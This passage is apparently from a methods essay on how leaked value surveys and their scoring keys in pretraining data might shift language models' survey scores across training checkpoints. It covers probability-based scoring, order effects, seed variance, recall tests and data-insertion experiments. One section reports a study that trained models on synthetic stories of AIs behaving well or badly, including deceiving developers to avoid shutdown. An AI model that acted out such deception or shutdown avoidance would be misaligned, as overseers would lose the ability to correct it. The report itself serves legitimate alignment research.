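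The researcher should therefore count item–key pairs by sequence, not by document. Biderman and colleagues did something similar for trivia questions, counting only sequences that contained all the important names from a question and its answer. For a survey, the researcher would count sequences that contain both the item and the text that gives its score or dimension. Pythia's batch viewer makes this straightforward because it returns whole sequences, according to Ecosyste.ms's copy of the instructions. Each sequence has 2,049 tokens, including an extra token at the end for the model to predict.

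### Why a new training stage is a poor test of exposure

Exposure to common items grows too evenly within a stage for the researcher to learn much from it, so the start of midtraining can seem more informative. For example, if an item had 40 matches in OLMo 2 1B's 4 trillion pretraining tokens and 20 in its 50 billion midtraining tokens, its rate would rise from 10 to 400 matches per trillion tokens. If the benevolence score rose at the same point, exposure to the survey would be an obvious possible cause.

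But almost everything else changes at that point too. Midtraining uses a different mix of sources, and the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the weights, falls steadily to zero. The new mix may include more question-and-answer text, which could help the model answer a questionnaire, or more writing that praises kindness. Either could raise the score even if the survey were not in the training data.

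Banaei and colleagues show how strong such background effects can be. They added documents to the training data for their OLMo 2 run and compared it with the official run, which used the same data without those documents. Research papers that neither run had trained on in this stage were about 4% more probable per token in the new run, apparently because the inserted documents included other research papers. Training on a paper itself added about another 2%. The inserted text made up 0.135% of the tokens, whereas a new training stage replaces the whole mix.

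A comparison within midtraining avoids most of these problems. The three released OLMo 2 1B midtraining runs use the same mix and learning-rate schedule and differ only in data order. With checkpoints every 1,000 steps, each interval covers about 4% of the stage, so an item with 20 copies has a 42% chance of being absent from any given interval. If the score changes at the same time in all three runs, the new mix or the falling learning rate is a more likely cause than the survey pages.

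## Measuring survey scores and item recall at each checkpoint

Once a researcher has dated the matches, they need to measure the model's survey score and its recall of the survey items at each checkpoint. Both are harder to measure in a partly trained base model than in a finished chatbot.

### Scoring a model that only continues text

A base model continues whatever text it receives. After PVQ item 12 and the question "How much is this person like you?", it might produce another portrait, the rest of a web form or the start of a blog post. At an early checkpoint, most sampled replies would be unusable.

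Researchers therefore read the model's probabilities instead. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* applied the usual procedure to 43 models, including Pythia. The prompt gives the question and the options, labelled A, B, C and so on, and ends with "Answer:". The researcher records the probability of each letter as the next token and rescales these probabilities so that they add up to 1. The expected score is then

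expected score = Σₖ *s*ₖ *p*ₖ

where *p*ₖ is the rescaled probability of option *k* and *s*ₖ is the number of points the scoring key gives it.

Suppose a checkpoint gives the six answers to item 12, from "Very much like me" to "Not like me at all", probabilities of 0.30, 0.25, 0.15, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. After inversion these answers are worth 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, so the expected score is 4.25. Scoring only the most likely answer would give 6, even if that answer's probability fell to 0.26. The expected score would fall too, which is useful because neighbouring checkpoints often differ only by such small changes in probability.

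However, rescaling hides the six letters' original combined probability. If it was only 3%, the model was mostly predicting something other than an answer, so the researcher should record this total next to each score. It also helps to record the normalised entropy, which is 1 when the probability is spread evenly across the six answers and 0 when one answer is certain. An expected score of 3.5 could come from an even spread, with an entropy of 1, or from an equal split between the two extreme answers, with an entropy of about 0.39.

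### Letters or written-out answers

Scoring by letter only works if the model can connect each letter with its option. In *OLMES*, a standard for testing language models, Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared letter scoring with completion scoring, which leaves the list of options out of the prompt and measures the probability of each written-out answer as a continuation.

When a later version of the first 7B OLMo was tested on MMLU throughout its training, its accuracy with lettered options stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, while completion scoring already showed progress. Late in training, the lettered format gave the better signal. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) also tested a 1.6-billion-parameter model in both formats during pretraining and reports that completion scoring was more reliable for tracking progress.

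Pythia's training ends at 300 billion tokens, so its models may never learn to answer multiple-choice questions by letter. OLMES tests each model with both letter answers and completion scoring, and keeps the better result. For the larger of its two Pythia models, completion scoring scored higher on all ten tasks.

A survey researcher can't use that rule, because "better" means more correct answers and survey questions have no correct answers. The researcher therefore has to choose the format in advance. Completion scoring is safer for pretraining checkpoints, and letter scoring can be a second measure for models that can answer by letter.

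Completion scoring has its own problem, which is length. A phrase's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long answers tend to score low. The PVQ has an extreme case: "Not like me" is the beginning of "Not like me at all", so the longer answer can never be more probable than the shorter one. Including the line break that ends each answer fixes this case but not the general problem. Gu and colleagues list four ways to score an answer *a* to a question *q*:

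- the raw log-probability, ln P(*a* | *q*)
- the log-probability divided by the number of tokens in the answer
- the log-probability divided by the number of characters in the answer
- the log-probability minus the answer's log-probability after a neutral prompt *u*, or ln P(*a* | *q*) − ln P(*a* | *u*)

Dividing each answer's probability by its probability without the portrait suits surveys best, because some rating phrases are more common than others. Suppose that after item 12 a checkpoint gives "Very much like me" a probability of 0.004 and "Not like me" 0.010. With the portrait removed from the prompt, the probabilities are 0.001 and 0.010. The portrait makes the first answer four times as likely and leaves the second unchanged, so the ratios of 4 and 1 favour "Very much like me" even though "Not like me" is more probable. Rescaling these ratios to add up to 1 gives the *p*ₖ for the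 expected score.

Gu and colleagues could compare the four methods by accuracy, but survey items have no correct answers, so the researcher should choose one method beforehand and check that the conclusion holds under another. The scores will differ between methods, since dividing by length brings the options' probabilities closer together and pulls the expected score towards 3.5.

### Controlling for order and wording

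When the prompt does list the options, their order matters. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* defines a model's A-bias as the average probability the model gives the letter A across all answer orders, minus 1/*k* for a question with *k* options. The bias was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer, which includes most Pythia models. It persisted when the study moved the label A elsewhere in the list.

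Averaging over every answer order, as the study did, would take 720 prompts per item for six options. For a rating scale, presenting the answers forwards and backwards takes two prompts per item. A model that responds only to position then averages exactly 3.5.

The size of the order effect varies across studies. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the scale for half of its samples and found a difference of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, which would be one point on the PVQ. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025), Qwen 2.5 7B chose the same answer in both orders for only 19% of the items on a sexism questionnaire. But in *AuAu* (2026), a test of authoritarian leanings, reversing the options changed the average score by only 0.03.

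Model size may be part of the explanation. *AuAu* included recent commercial models such as Gemini 3, while the other two results come from small open models. *AuAu* also averaged the changes across models, so increases in some could cancel decreases in others. Base checkpoints are probably closer to the small open models.

The same cancellation can happen between items. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026), which studies how models come to defer to users' opinions, checks for it by correlating the item results from two answer orders. It converts the correlation *r* into a reliability:

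reliability = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

For one measure in Olmo 3 7B Instruct, agreement between two prompt wordings was 0.92, but reliability across answer orders was −0.01. A researcher who had only reworded the prompt would have thought the measure was stable. For some comparisons, the study includes only finished models with a median order reliability of at least 0.5, and researchers could apply the same cutoff to every checkpoint.

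Rewording the items alone is also not enough. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave the BFI and the Short Dark Triad to 13 instruction-tuned models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used five personas (invented people) and five equivalent versions each of the persona description, instruction, item and option labels, making 625 prompts per item for each persona.

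They compared answer distributions using the 1-Wasserstein distance, the average number of scale steps the probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. On the BFI, the answer distributions for equivalent prompts were 0.50 to 1.05 steps apart on average, depending on the model. In most models, changing the instruction or the option labels shifted the answers more than rewording the item did.

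A checkpoint study therefore needs several prompt frames, meaning different instructions and layouts around the same item. For *Value Portrait*, Han and colleagues averaged each model's answers over six prompts, using three frames with two answer orders each. Applying these six prompts to the original wording and four paraphrases gives 30 prompts per item, or 630 per checkpoint for the 21-item PVQ. Testing all 154 checkpoints of a Pythia model would take about 97,000 short prompts, which is feasible.

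The researcher can average scores over frames and answer orders but should keep those for the original wording and the paraphrases separate, because a gap that opens between them is evidence of contamination. It also helps to record both the signed and the absolute differences between prompts, as *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026) does. The signed difference shows whether a prompt shifts scores in one direction, and the absolute difference captures shifts that cancel out when averaged.

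*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect? (2023)* reports that shuffling the answer options slightly reduced how closely its models matched public opinion but left their overall ranking the same. That is somewhat reassuring, but a stable ranking across models doesn't guarantee that small changes within one model, which a checkpoint study depends on, are reliable.

### How learning the answer format moves a score

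Even with all these controls, a score can change because the model has learned how questionnaires work. As a simple model, suppose a checkpoint uses the rating scale properly for a fraction λ of its probability and spreads the rest evenly. On a six-point scale, its score is

score = 3.5 + λ(*v* − 3.5)

where *v* is the score it would get if it always used the scale properly. Let *v* be 5.2 for benevolence and stay there. If λ grows from 0.06 to 0.82, the score rises from 3.6 to 4.9. This is the same rise as in the invented example of steps 20,000 and 60,000, but the model's leaning never changed.

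Format learning should affect the other values too. If *v* is 2.5 for power, the power score falls from 3.44 to 2.68 over the same steps. All ten scores move away from 3.5 in proportion to the distance between their *v* and 3.5, so their ranking stays the same. If benevolence rises while the other nine do not change, format learning is a poor explanation. Real models won't follow the formula this closely, since some items are easier to process than others.

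The researcher can also test directly whether a checkpoint can use the questionnaire. She puts a short description of a generous person before item 12 and asks how well the portrait fits that person, then repeats this with a selfish person. A checkpoint that can use the questionnaire should give the generous person a much higher score. If the gap is close to zero, the model's own benevolence score means little. If the gap widens over the same interval as the benevolence score rises, the model may just have learned the format.

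The personas in the study by Schwager and colleagues served a similar purpose. In models with fewer than a billion parameters, persona explained almost none of the variation in the answers. Some small models also barely reacted to certain prompt changes, which could look like stability, but Schwager and colleagues think these models failed to process that part of the prompt.

Worked examples in the prompt can teach the model the answer format. OLMES puts five question-answer pairs before each test question and balances the correct letters among them. Survey examples would need ratings, which the model might copy, so the examples should cover the whole scale and be about a topic unrelated to values, such as food.

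### How much scores vary between training runs

Some differences between checkpoints are due to chance, and repeated training runs show how large these can be. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) compares the ten versions of each small Pythia model, which were trained with different seeds. The seed changes the starting weights, the data order and which documents share a sequence.

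The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice tasks and measured how often two versions gave the same answer, using Cohen's κ:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Agreement between seeds (κ) peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, then settled near 0.5 from step 10,000 to the end. On a four-option test with 25% chance agreement, a κ of 0.5 means that two versions give the same answer 62.5% of the time. Their overall accuracy was still usually similar. Averages over hundreds of questions can be stable even when individual answers aren't. The PVQ benevolence score averages only two items, so much less of this variation cancels out.

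Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that agreement between seeds was high at step 1,000 because all the models started with the same wrong default answer, so early agreement is not a sign of quality.

Individual answers also keep changing late in a run. Agreement between a checkpoint and the final model was about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until step 10,000, and then rose until the end of training. It is therefore not unusual for the answer to a single PVQ item to change between two checkpoints.

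Two of the 50 runs, both of 410-million-parameter models, were outliers with sudden jumps in training loss and drops in accuracy. Someone who trained only one of these two could not have known it was unusual.

The study's gender-bias tests are its closest equivalent to a value survey. Their results varied widely between seeds, which van der Wal and colleagues attribute to unreliable tests, for instance ones with too few or badly written items, rather than to real differences in bias. Scores on a 21-item questionnaire could easily vary for the same reason.

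To apply this to the PVQ, a researcher would give the survey to all ten versions at the same training steps and compute the standard deviation of their score changes. If that standard deviation is 0.4 between two checkpoints, a rise of 0.3 in one version is unremarkable. These models are small, so the estimate may not carry over to a 7B model. For a larger model with a single run, the next best comparison is the score changes over training intervals that contained no survey pages.

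### The five recall tests of Han and colleagues

Recall is the step between exposure and score, so if a model trained on the PVQ but shows no memory of it, the survey page is a less likely cause of a score change. The most detailed recall study so far is the contamination study by Han and colleagues (Findings of EACL 2026). It gave five tests to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba's Qwen family and the GLM family. The tests covered the 44-item BFI, the 40-item PVQ, the MFQ and the Short Dark Triad, with three runs of each.

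| Test | What the model has to do | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item reconstruction | Write the item, given the survey's name and the item number | Similarity 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.32, from a definition of the dimension |
| Keyword completion | Fill in the item's most informative word | 39% correct | 79% | 16–41%, from the weaker models |
| Dimension matching | Pick the dimension the item measures | F1 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.20 for the BFI, from guessing |
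| Option scoring | Give the points for each answer option | Average error 0.44 | 0.01 | 1.60 or 1.94, from guessing |
| Target score | Choose the answer that earns a given score | Average error 0.45 | 0.10 | 1.73 or 2.17, from guessing |

Similarity is the cosine similarity between the model's text and the real item. F1 combines the rates at which items are wrongly assigned to a dimension and wrongly left out, and is 1 for perfect results. Each error has two baselines, one for five-point scales and one for six-point scales. For keywords, the baseline is the 10th percentile of the 21 models' results on each survey.

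The BFI and the PVQ showed the strongest signs of contamination. On the PVQ, the models completed 57% of the keywords, compared with 31–35% on the other surveys. Han and colleagues conclude that most of the models are contaminated and can adjust their answers to reach a target score.

### Memory of the survey or understanding of the items

In the reconstruction test, the average model scored slightly higher than a generic definition of the dimension on the BFI (0.36 against 0.32), but lower on the PVQ (0.37 against 0.41) and much lower on the MFQ (0.17 against 0.30). A model could get these scores by knowing roughly what each survey is about.

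GPT-5, by contrast, had a similarity of 0.67 on the BFI, and a language model that rated its reconstructions from 1 to 6 gave them an average of 5.74. GPT-5 very likely trained on the BFI, since it could write nearly the right sentence for a given item number. On the PVQ, however, the same judge gave it only 2.77.

The similarity score excludes refusals, which makes some of the averages unreliable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a similarity of 0.95 on the MFQ, the highest in the study, but it refused 96.9% of the requests. With 32 items and three runs, its score is based on about three answers.

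The nearly perfect dimension matching is even weaker evidence of memorization, because the prompt lists the possible dimensions and psychologists write items to express the dimension they measure. A reader who had never seen the PVQ could match "help the people around her" to benevolence. A fair test would add newly written items for the same dimensions. If a model also scores 0.94 on those, its score on the original items is not evidence that it memorized them.

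The prompts in both scoring tests name the dimension and tell the model to reverse the score if necessary. A model can work out that finding fault with others is the opposite of agreeableness, so low errors may reflect good reasoning rather than recall. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, had an average error of 2.25 on the BFI, which is worse than guessing. Reversing the entire five-point scale would give an error of 2.4, so the model may have understood the items but numbered the answers in the wrong direction.

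Keyword completion is the best of the five for detecting memory of the wording, but accuracy also depends on how predictable the missing word is. Most English speakers could complete "tends to find ... with others". PVQ items may be especially easy to complete because the second sentence of a portrait often explains the first.

Larger models in a family usually did better, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that contamination grows with size. But larger models also understand instructions better, and these tests can't separate that effect from contamination. None of the 21 models comes with its pretraining data, and Han and colleagues didn't search any corpus, so they can't link a high score to a specific page in the training data.

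### Recall tests for checkpoints

Base checkpoints can't follow the instructions in these tests, but a researcher can turn most of the tests into comparisons of probabilities. The versions below are proposals, not established tests for surveys.

The first replaces item reconstruction. It compares the item's original wording with *J* paraphrases of similar length:

margin(*t*) = ln *P*ₜ(original) / *n* − average over *j* of [ln *P*ₜ(paraphrase *j*) / *n*ⱼ]

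Here *P*ₜ is the probability at step *t*, and *n* and *n*ⱼ are the numbers of tokens. Training makes ordinary English more probable, and subtracting the paraphrases removes most of that increase. The margin may be above zero even without exposure, because the original may be better written, so the change in the margin matters more than its size. The researcher should check that the paraphrases don't occur in the corpus. Schwager and colleagues used a published set of validated paraphrases for the BFI and the Short Dark Triad, which would be a good starting point.

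A single exposure will probably have little effect. If a portrait gained the 2% per token that Banaei and colleagues measured for research papers, its margin would rise by 0.02, for example from 0.30 to 0.32. A 25-token portrait would then be about 64% more probable as a whole. Noise could easily hide this change for one item, so the researcher should average the change over the survey and compare it with the change for items that had no match in the interval.

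A base model predicts text from left to right, so in keyword completion it can't use the words after a gap. Scoring the complete item with the original keyword, and again with several plausible substitutes, solves this. For item 12, "help the people around her" could be compared with "support the people around her". A rise in the original's score relative to the substitutes after exposure indicates recall.

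For dimension matching, the prompt gives a PVQ item followed by "This statement measures the value of". The researcher measures how much the item raises the probability of "benevolence" compared with the same prompt without the item, then repeats this with a newly written item about kindness. If the probability rises equally for both items, the model has got better at understanding such statements. If it rises only for the PVQ item, the model has probably learned the connection from a text about the survey.

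Item numbers offer one way to test whether a model has memorized the scoring instructions, which none of these tests shows. The numbers can't be worked out from the meaning of the items, so after "Benevolence: items 12 and", a model that has memorized the key to the 21-item PVQ should give "18" a higher probability than other numbers. The BFI's agreeableness items are numbered 2, 7, 12, 17 and so on in steps of five, so a model could continue the sequence without having memorized the key. A better test for the BFI is whether the model puts the R for reverse scoring after the right numbers.

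### Reading recall and score changes together

For each interval, a researcher now has the change in recall, the change in score on the original items, and the change in score on the paraphrases.

| Recall | Score on original items | Score on paraphrases | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Changes | Stays | Contamination |
| Rises | Changes | Changes | Contamination that spread, or a change in disposition at the same time |
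| Rises | Stays | Stays | The model learned the text, but this didn't affect its answers |
| Stays | Changes | Changes | A change in disposition, or format learning |
| Stays | Changes | Stays | Chance, a prompt artefact or a recall test that missed something |
| Stays | Stays | Stays | No detectable effect |

The case for contamination is much stronger if the model also recalls the key and its score moves towards the numbers on the page.

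The second row is the hardest to interpret because an effect that extends to the paraphrases can still come from a leak, as the MuSR results of Spiesberger and colleagues suggest. Also testing the checkpoints on everyday dilemmas can help separate the two readings.

If recall rises but the score doesn't, the researcher should check where the score started. If a model already scores 4.8 on item 12 and then learns that the average is 4.84, matching that average would raise its score by only 0.04.

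When recall stays flat and both scores change, the model may have learned to use the format, or its disposition may have shifted. Comparing its scores under the generous and selfish personas can distinguish the two explanations. If the gap between those scores was already wide before the change and didn't grow, the model could already use the format, so a shift in disposition is more likely.

The checkpoints after the change provide another test, because a model's memory of a page often fades as training continues on other text. If the recall margin shrinks over the next few thousand steps and the score moves back toward its earlier level, the two are probably connected. If the score stays at its new level after recall has faded, the change is more likely to have another cause.

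## How much exposure changes a model: experiments that alter the training data

In an ordinary training run, the choice of which surveys the model trains on, how often and when is not randomized. Items with many copies on the web may also be written in the plainest English, so a model could assign them high probability even without the copies. To isolate the effect of exposure, an experimenter takes a set of similar documents, randomly chooses which to insert, how many times and at which training steps, and leaves the rest of the data unchanged. On average, any difference between the inserted and left-out documents then comes from the insertion.

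The main experiments added exam questions, books, biographies and research papers, rather than value surveys, to the training data. Their results still help a researcher judge whether a few survey pages could plausibly have changed a model's score.

### Memory that a model doesn't use

Inbal Magar and Roy Schwartz (2022), in *Data Contamination*, distinguished between remembering a test and benefiting from it. They pretrained BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, on Wikipedia mixed with labelled test examples, and then fine-tuned it on the task. In some cases the model did better on examples it had seen in pretraining, but in others it had memorised those examples and did no better on them. Similarly, a model exposed to a survey might complete item 12 and give its published average, yet rate the portrait as it did before.

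Bordt and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, tested how long such an advantage lasts by inserting benchmark questions up to 144 times into the training data of models with up to 1.6 billion parameters. A few copies inflated the scores of models trained on the "Chinchilla" amount of data, about 20 tokens per parameter, which roughly gives the best model for a fixed computing budget. When training went beyond five times that amount, the advantage from even 144 copies could disappear.

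The Pythia 12B model had 25 training tokens per parameter, slightly more than the Chinchilla amount, while the 1B model had about 300, or 15 times the Chinchilla amount. A survey page that appeared early in training is therefore more likely to have had a lasting effect on the 12B model.

### Copies relative to corpus size

In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues trained models in pairs, with a standard version trained only on web text and a perturbed version trained on the same text plus book passages, biographies, chats and test questions. The eight core models cover both versions at two sizes (1 and 8 billion parameters) and two amounts of training text (100 and 500 billion tokens).

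The team inserted each example into the training data a randomly chosen number of times, from 0 to 256. Together the copies made up 0.08% of the smaller corpus and 0.016% of the larger one, and they didn't harm the models' general abilities. To keep the counts accurate, the team searched the web text with infini-gram and removed 7,540 documents that already contained an inserted text. For short test questions, they instead dropped any question already in the corpus.

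The table shows how well two perturbed models remembered exam questions from MMLU. It gives the chance that a model assigns a higher average log-probability per token to a randomly chosen inserted question than to a randomly chosen one that was not inserted. A model with no memory of the questions would score about 50%. Both models trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Copies | 8B model | 1B model |
|---|---|---|
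| 1 | 53% | 50% |
| 4 | 63% | 52% |
| 16 | 86% | 58% |
| 64 | 100% | 75% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

The standard 8B model, which never trained on these questions, scores between 46% and 51% in the same comparisons, so the 53% for one copy is barely distinguishable from chance. Model size makes a large difference at intermediate numbers of copies. Sixteen copies left a clear memory in the 8B model but only a faint one in the 1B model.

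The same number of copies left a weaker memory in the models that trained on more text. Wei and colleagues conclude that memory depends on how often a text occurs relative to the size of the corpus, which makes a raw count hard to interpret. For example, a survey item with 57 copies in OLMo 2's 4 trillion pretraining tokens occurs about 14 times per trillion. That rate falls between the rows for 4 and 16 copies in a run of 500 billion tokens, which correspond to 8 and 32 copies per trillion. If the pattern continues in a run eight times as long, an 8B model would remember the item's wording moderately well, and a 1B model's memory of it would be hard to detect.

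### What carries over to other items and formats

A single copy raised the accuracy of the models trained on 100 billion tokens on three of the inserted test sets. On questions with no inserted copies, the perturbed models did about as well as the standard ones, apart from small improvements on a trivia test and in some versions of a sentence-completion test.

On WinoGrande, training on one question could even hurt performance on a similar one. In WinoGrande, a model must choose which of two things a sentence refers to, and each sentence has a partner in which a small change reverses the answer. After training on one sentence of a pair, the models did worse on its partner than on unrelated new sentences. Reversed survey items could cause the same problem. A model that had learned to agree with "tends to find fault with others" might also agree with "rarely finds fault with others", even though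 agreement with the two items should be scored in opposite directions.

Format also mattered. When the training data contained WinoGrande questions in multiple-choice form but the test used a fill-in-the-blank format, accuracy could fall as the number of copies rose. A checkpoint study that scores written-out answers could therefore miss the effect of training on pages with a lettered or numbered scale, or get its direction wrong.

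Wei and colleagues also trained a 1B and an 8B model on text that was reworded each time it appeared, instead of on exact copies. Both models scored at chance on the original MMLU questions. Rewording worked much better for biographies of invented people. When each biography appeared many times, the 8B model could pick out a person's details from the name alone more accurately than the model trained on exact copies.

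The MMLU failure may be partly due to weak models, since the standard 8B model trained on 100 billion tokens got 28% right, close to the 25% expected from guessing on this four-option test. The failure also contrasts with Spiesberger and colleagues' work on semantic duplicates, where fine-tuning on reworded tests raised scores. The link between a survey item and the value it measures, such as benevolence, is more like a biographical fact than an exam answer, so varied descriptions of the survey in textbooks and papers might teach a model this link better than many copies of one handout.

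ELLie, a test of sentences that leave words out, shows how near-duplicates can spoil an experiment. Many of its questions share a first sentence, and the random draw gave related questions different numbers of copies. The standard models scored near zero, but the perturbed models correctly answered more than half of the questions that had been given zero copies, because they had trained on almost identical ones. An experiment that inserts some items from a survey and uses the rest as controls runs the same risk.

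### One exposure, measured against a twin

The OLMo 2 1B midtraining experiment by Banaei and colleagues could detect much fainter traces. They formed 7,814 pairs of documents with similar sources, lengths and difficulty, and flipped a coin to decide which document of each pair to insert. The official run, which lacked the inserted documents, served as the twin. For each document, they computed its gain, which is its average log-probability per token in the new run minus that in the twin. Then

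effect of exposure = average over pairs of (gain of the inserted document − gain of its partner)

The main analysis covers 4,832 pairs of documents that the researchers had checked against the earlier training data, with one copy of each inserted document. The effect was 0.0221, or about 2.2% per token, and the inserted document gained more than its partner in 85.4% of pairs. This effect almost disappears without the twin model as a baseline. An inserted document ranked above a left-out one 76.7% of the time when the researchers subtracted the twin's log-probabilities from the new model's, but 51.9% of the time when they used the new model's alone.

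For research papers with several copies, the effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies:

| Copies | Gain in log-probability per token | Increase in probability per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 107% |

These results suggest that the 1B column in the MMLU table doesn't show a threshold below which copies have no effect. A few copies probably change the model, but without a twin to compare against, the ordinary differences between questions hide the change.

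The benefit only partly carried over to another version of the same text. In one group, the team inserted the LaTeX source of research papers, which includes formatting commands, and later tested the model on text extracted from the PDFs. The gain on the PDF text was about a third of the gain on the LaTeX source (95% interval 10% to 53%).

All of these figures are changes in probability, not in what the model can recite or how it answers a question.

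### Finding a reference for a real survey page

A researcher studying a survey page in released data has no otherwise identical model trained without that page. A run with another seed can be nearly as good a reference. Banaei and colleagues needed 14 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the exposure when their reference was an official run with a different data order, compared with 13 when it was a model identical except for the exposure and 87 when it was the checkpoint from before midtraining.

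Their other-seed run didn't contain the inserted documents, whereas the official runs all contain the same survey pages. But the official runs see their data in different orders, so at some steps one run may have trained on a survey page that another hasn't reached. The second run can then serve as the reference. If the page comes early in one run and late in the other, this comparison is possible for a long stretch of training.

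The researcher also needs similar documents that the model hasn't trained on. One check compared 13 research papers that had never been inserted into the training data with posts from a question-and-answer site. The test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials, because training on the inserted papers had led the model to assign higher probability to research papers in general. For a survey, newly written items in the same style are a much safer comparison than ordinary sentences.

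### Whether late exposure counts for more

Biderman and colleagues tested whether the position of a sequence in Pythia's training predicts whether the finished model can reproduce it. They gave the model the first 32 tokens of a sequence and checked whether it continued with exactly the next 32. The reproduced sequences were spread across training about as evenly as expected by chance, so position seemed to make little difference.

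Wei and colleagues found the opposite when they trained six 1B models on 100 billion tokens each and inserted the texts during only part of each run. The model that trained on the texts only in the first quarter showed no memorization of them at the end of the run, while the one that trained on them only in the last quarter showed more than the model whose copies were spread over the whole run. At the intermediate checkpoints, memorization of texts with 256 copies rose until the insertions ended and then faded, which agrees with the forgetting that Bordt and colleagues reported.

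The OLMo 2 twin gives a third answer. A document from early in midtraining was about as detectable in the final model as one from near the end. But the checkpoints show that the early documents had faded a lot:

| When the model trained on the document | Gain at its peak | Share left at the end | Gain left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | About 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | About 0.018 |

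The learning rate, which falls to zero during OLMo 2's midtraining, explains much of this pattern. Early documents change the weights more, but their effect has longer to fade, and by the end of training these two differences nearly cancel. In the Hubble runs, the learning rate falls only to a tenth of its peak, so the model can still strongly memorize copies it sees late in training.

The Pythia result is harder to compare because it relies on exact recitation, which is a demanding test. A sequence that a model can recite exactly probably has other copies in the training data, and if so, we can learn little from the position of any one copy.

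Late exposure can therefore matter more, but how much more depends on the training schedule. The final model is not a reliable test of whether an early survey page had an effect, because the effect can fade during later training. In the OLMo 2 experiment, about 68% of the peak effect remained after another 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The first checkpoint after the page is the best one to test, but in this experiment it came an average of 495 steps after the document, so the true peaks were probably higher.

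Post-training removed little of the effect. Banaei and colleagues put both the new model and its twin through the official post-training recipe. After fine-tuning on conversations, 70% of the average effect remained. This rose to 90% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and was 89% after reinforcement learning. However, the documents with the largest effects before post-training often did not have the largest effects afterwards (the correlation was 0.32). In an instruction-tuned model, an average over a whole survey is therefore more trustworthy than the result for a single item.

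### Changing the text without adding a survey

Scores can also change when the training data is altered in ways that have nothing to do with a survey. Biderman and colleagues repeated the last 7% of training from Pythia checkpoints, with masculine pronouns in the data changed to feminine ones. This generally made stereotyped answers less likely on two tests of gender stereotypes, although it added no test questions to the data. Van der Wal and colleagues found that gender-bias scores vary widely between seeds, so the exact size of these shifts is uncertain.

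*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) trained 6.9B-parameter models on 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining data, varying the text about AI systems. One model was trained on data filtered to remove most discussion of AI. Others were trained on ordinary data plus synthetic articles, lectures and stories in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts either well or badly. When these synthetic documents were included throughout training, they made up about 1% of the training data.

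The test consisted of 4,174 scenarios, each with a safe option and a harmful one, such as deceiving the developers to avoid a shutdown. The researchers had generated the synthetic documents from 2,671 of these scenarios, with about 2,800 documents per scenario for each kind of behaviour, so the documents come close to giving the model the answers to those scenarios. The other 1,503 scenarios came from textbooks and had no documents of their own, so they are the better test of whether the model's behaviour changed in general.

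The table gives the percentage of harmful choices on the textbook scenarios. The last column is for the same models after post-training, without a system prompt (a standing instruction to the assistant).

| Training text about AI | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 39.6 | 29.2 |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 21.7 | 24.6 |
| Bad behaviour, throughout training | 40.1 | 19.0 |
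| Bad behaviour, midtraining only | 59.8 | 37.9 |
| Bad behaviour, after midtraining only | 67.9 | 39.0 |
| Good behaviour, throughout training | 5.9 | 9.6 |
| Good behaviour, midtraining only | 4.3 | 21.6 |
| Good behaviour, after midtraining only | 0.6 | 12.6 |

In the base models, synthetic text added late in training had the largest effect, even though the models in the "after midtraining only" rows trained on only about 500 million tokens of it, compared with 5.5 billion for the models that had it throughout. Post-training narrowed most of the gaps and changed some of the rankings. Afterwards, the model that had trained on bad behaviour throughout made fewer harmful choices than the one with ordinary data. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to remove, but they don't test this. They trained only one model per condition,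 so some of the smaller differences could be due to variation between training runs.

The change was also fairly narrow. The researchers gave the base models a personality test with 8,000 multiple-choice questions on the Big Five traits and three "dark" traits. The Big Five scores barely differed between the models. The model whose training data included good AI behaviour scored lower on manipulativeness and psychopathy than the model trained on ordinary data, but post-training removed most of the differences in dark traits.

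In another comparison, Tice and colleagues added 881 million tokens of classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI companion, which worked far less well than the documents about high-stakes choices. They say the main reason may be that those documents resembled the test. Even the textbook scenarios covered topics close to those in the synthetic documents.

Value-laden text in the same interval as a survey page could therefore have caused a score change by itself. But adding "positive" text doesn't seem to move every score, so the researcher has to look for text related to the content of the items and the kind of respondent in the prompt. For example, stories about AI may change a model's PVQ scores when the prompt addresses it as an AI, but not when the prompt is about an ordinary person.

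### An experiment with a survey and its key

No published experiment appears to have inserted a value survey into pretraining data with and without its scoring key. Such an experiment would be the most direct test of whether a leaked survey changes a model's score, and the methods above are enough to run it.

The real PVQ is a poor choice, because the base corpus may already contain it. The experimenter could instead write 40 short surveys with ten items each, four for each of Schwartz's ten values, and check that none of the items is in the corpus. She would then prepare four versions of every survey page:

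1. The items and the answer scale.
2. The items, the scale and a key that says which value they measure.
3. The same page as version 2, plus invented averages showing that most people strongly resemble the portraits.
4. The same page as version 3, with each average *m* on the six-point scale changed to 7 − *m*, so that most people don't resemble the portraits.

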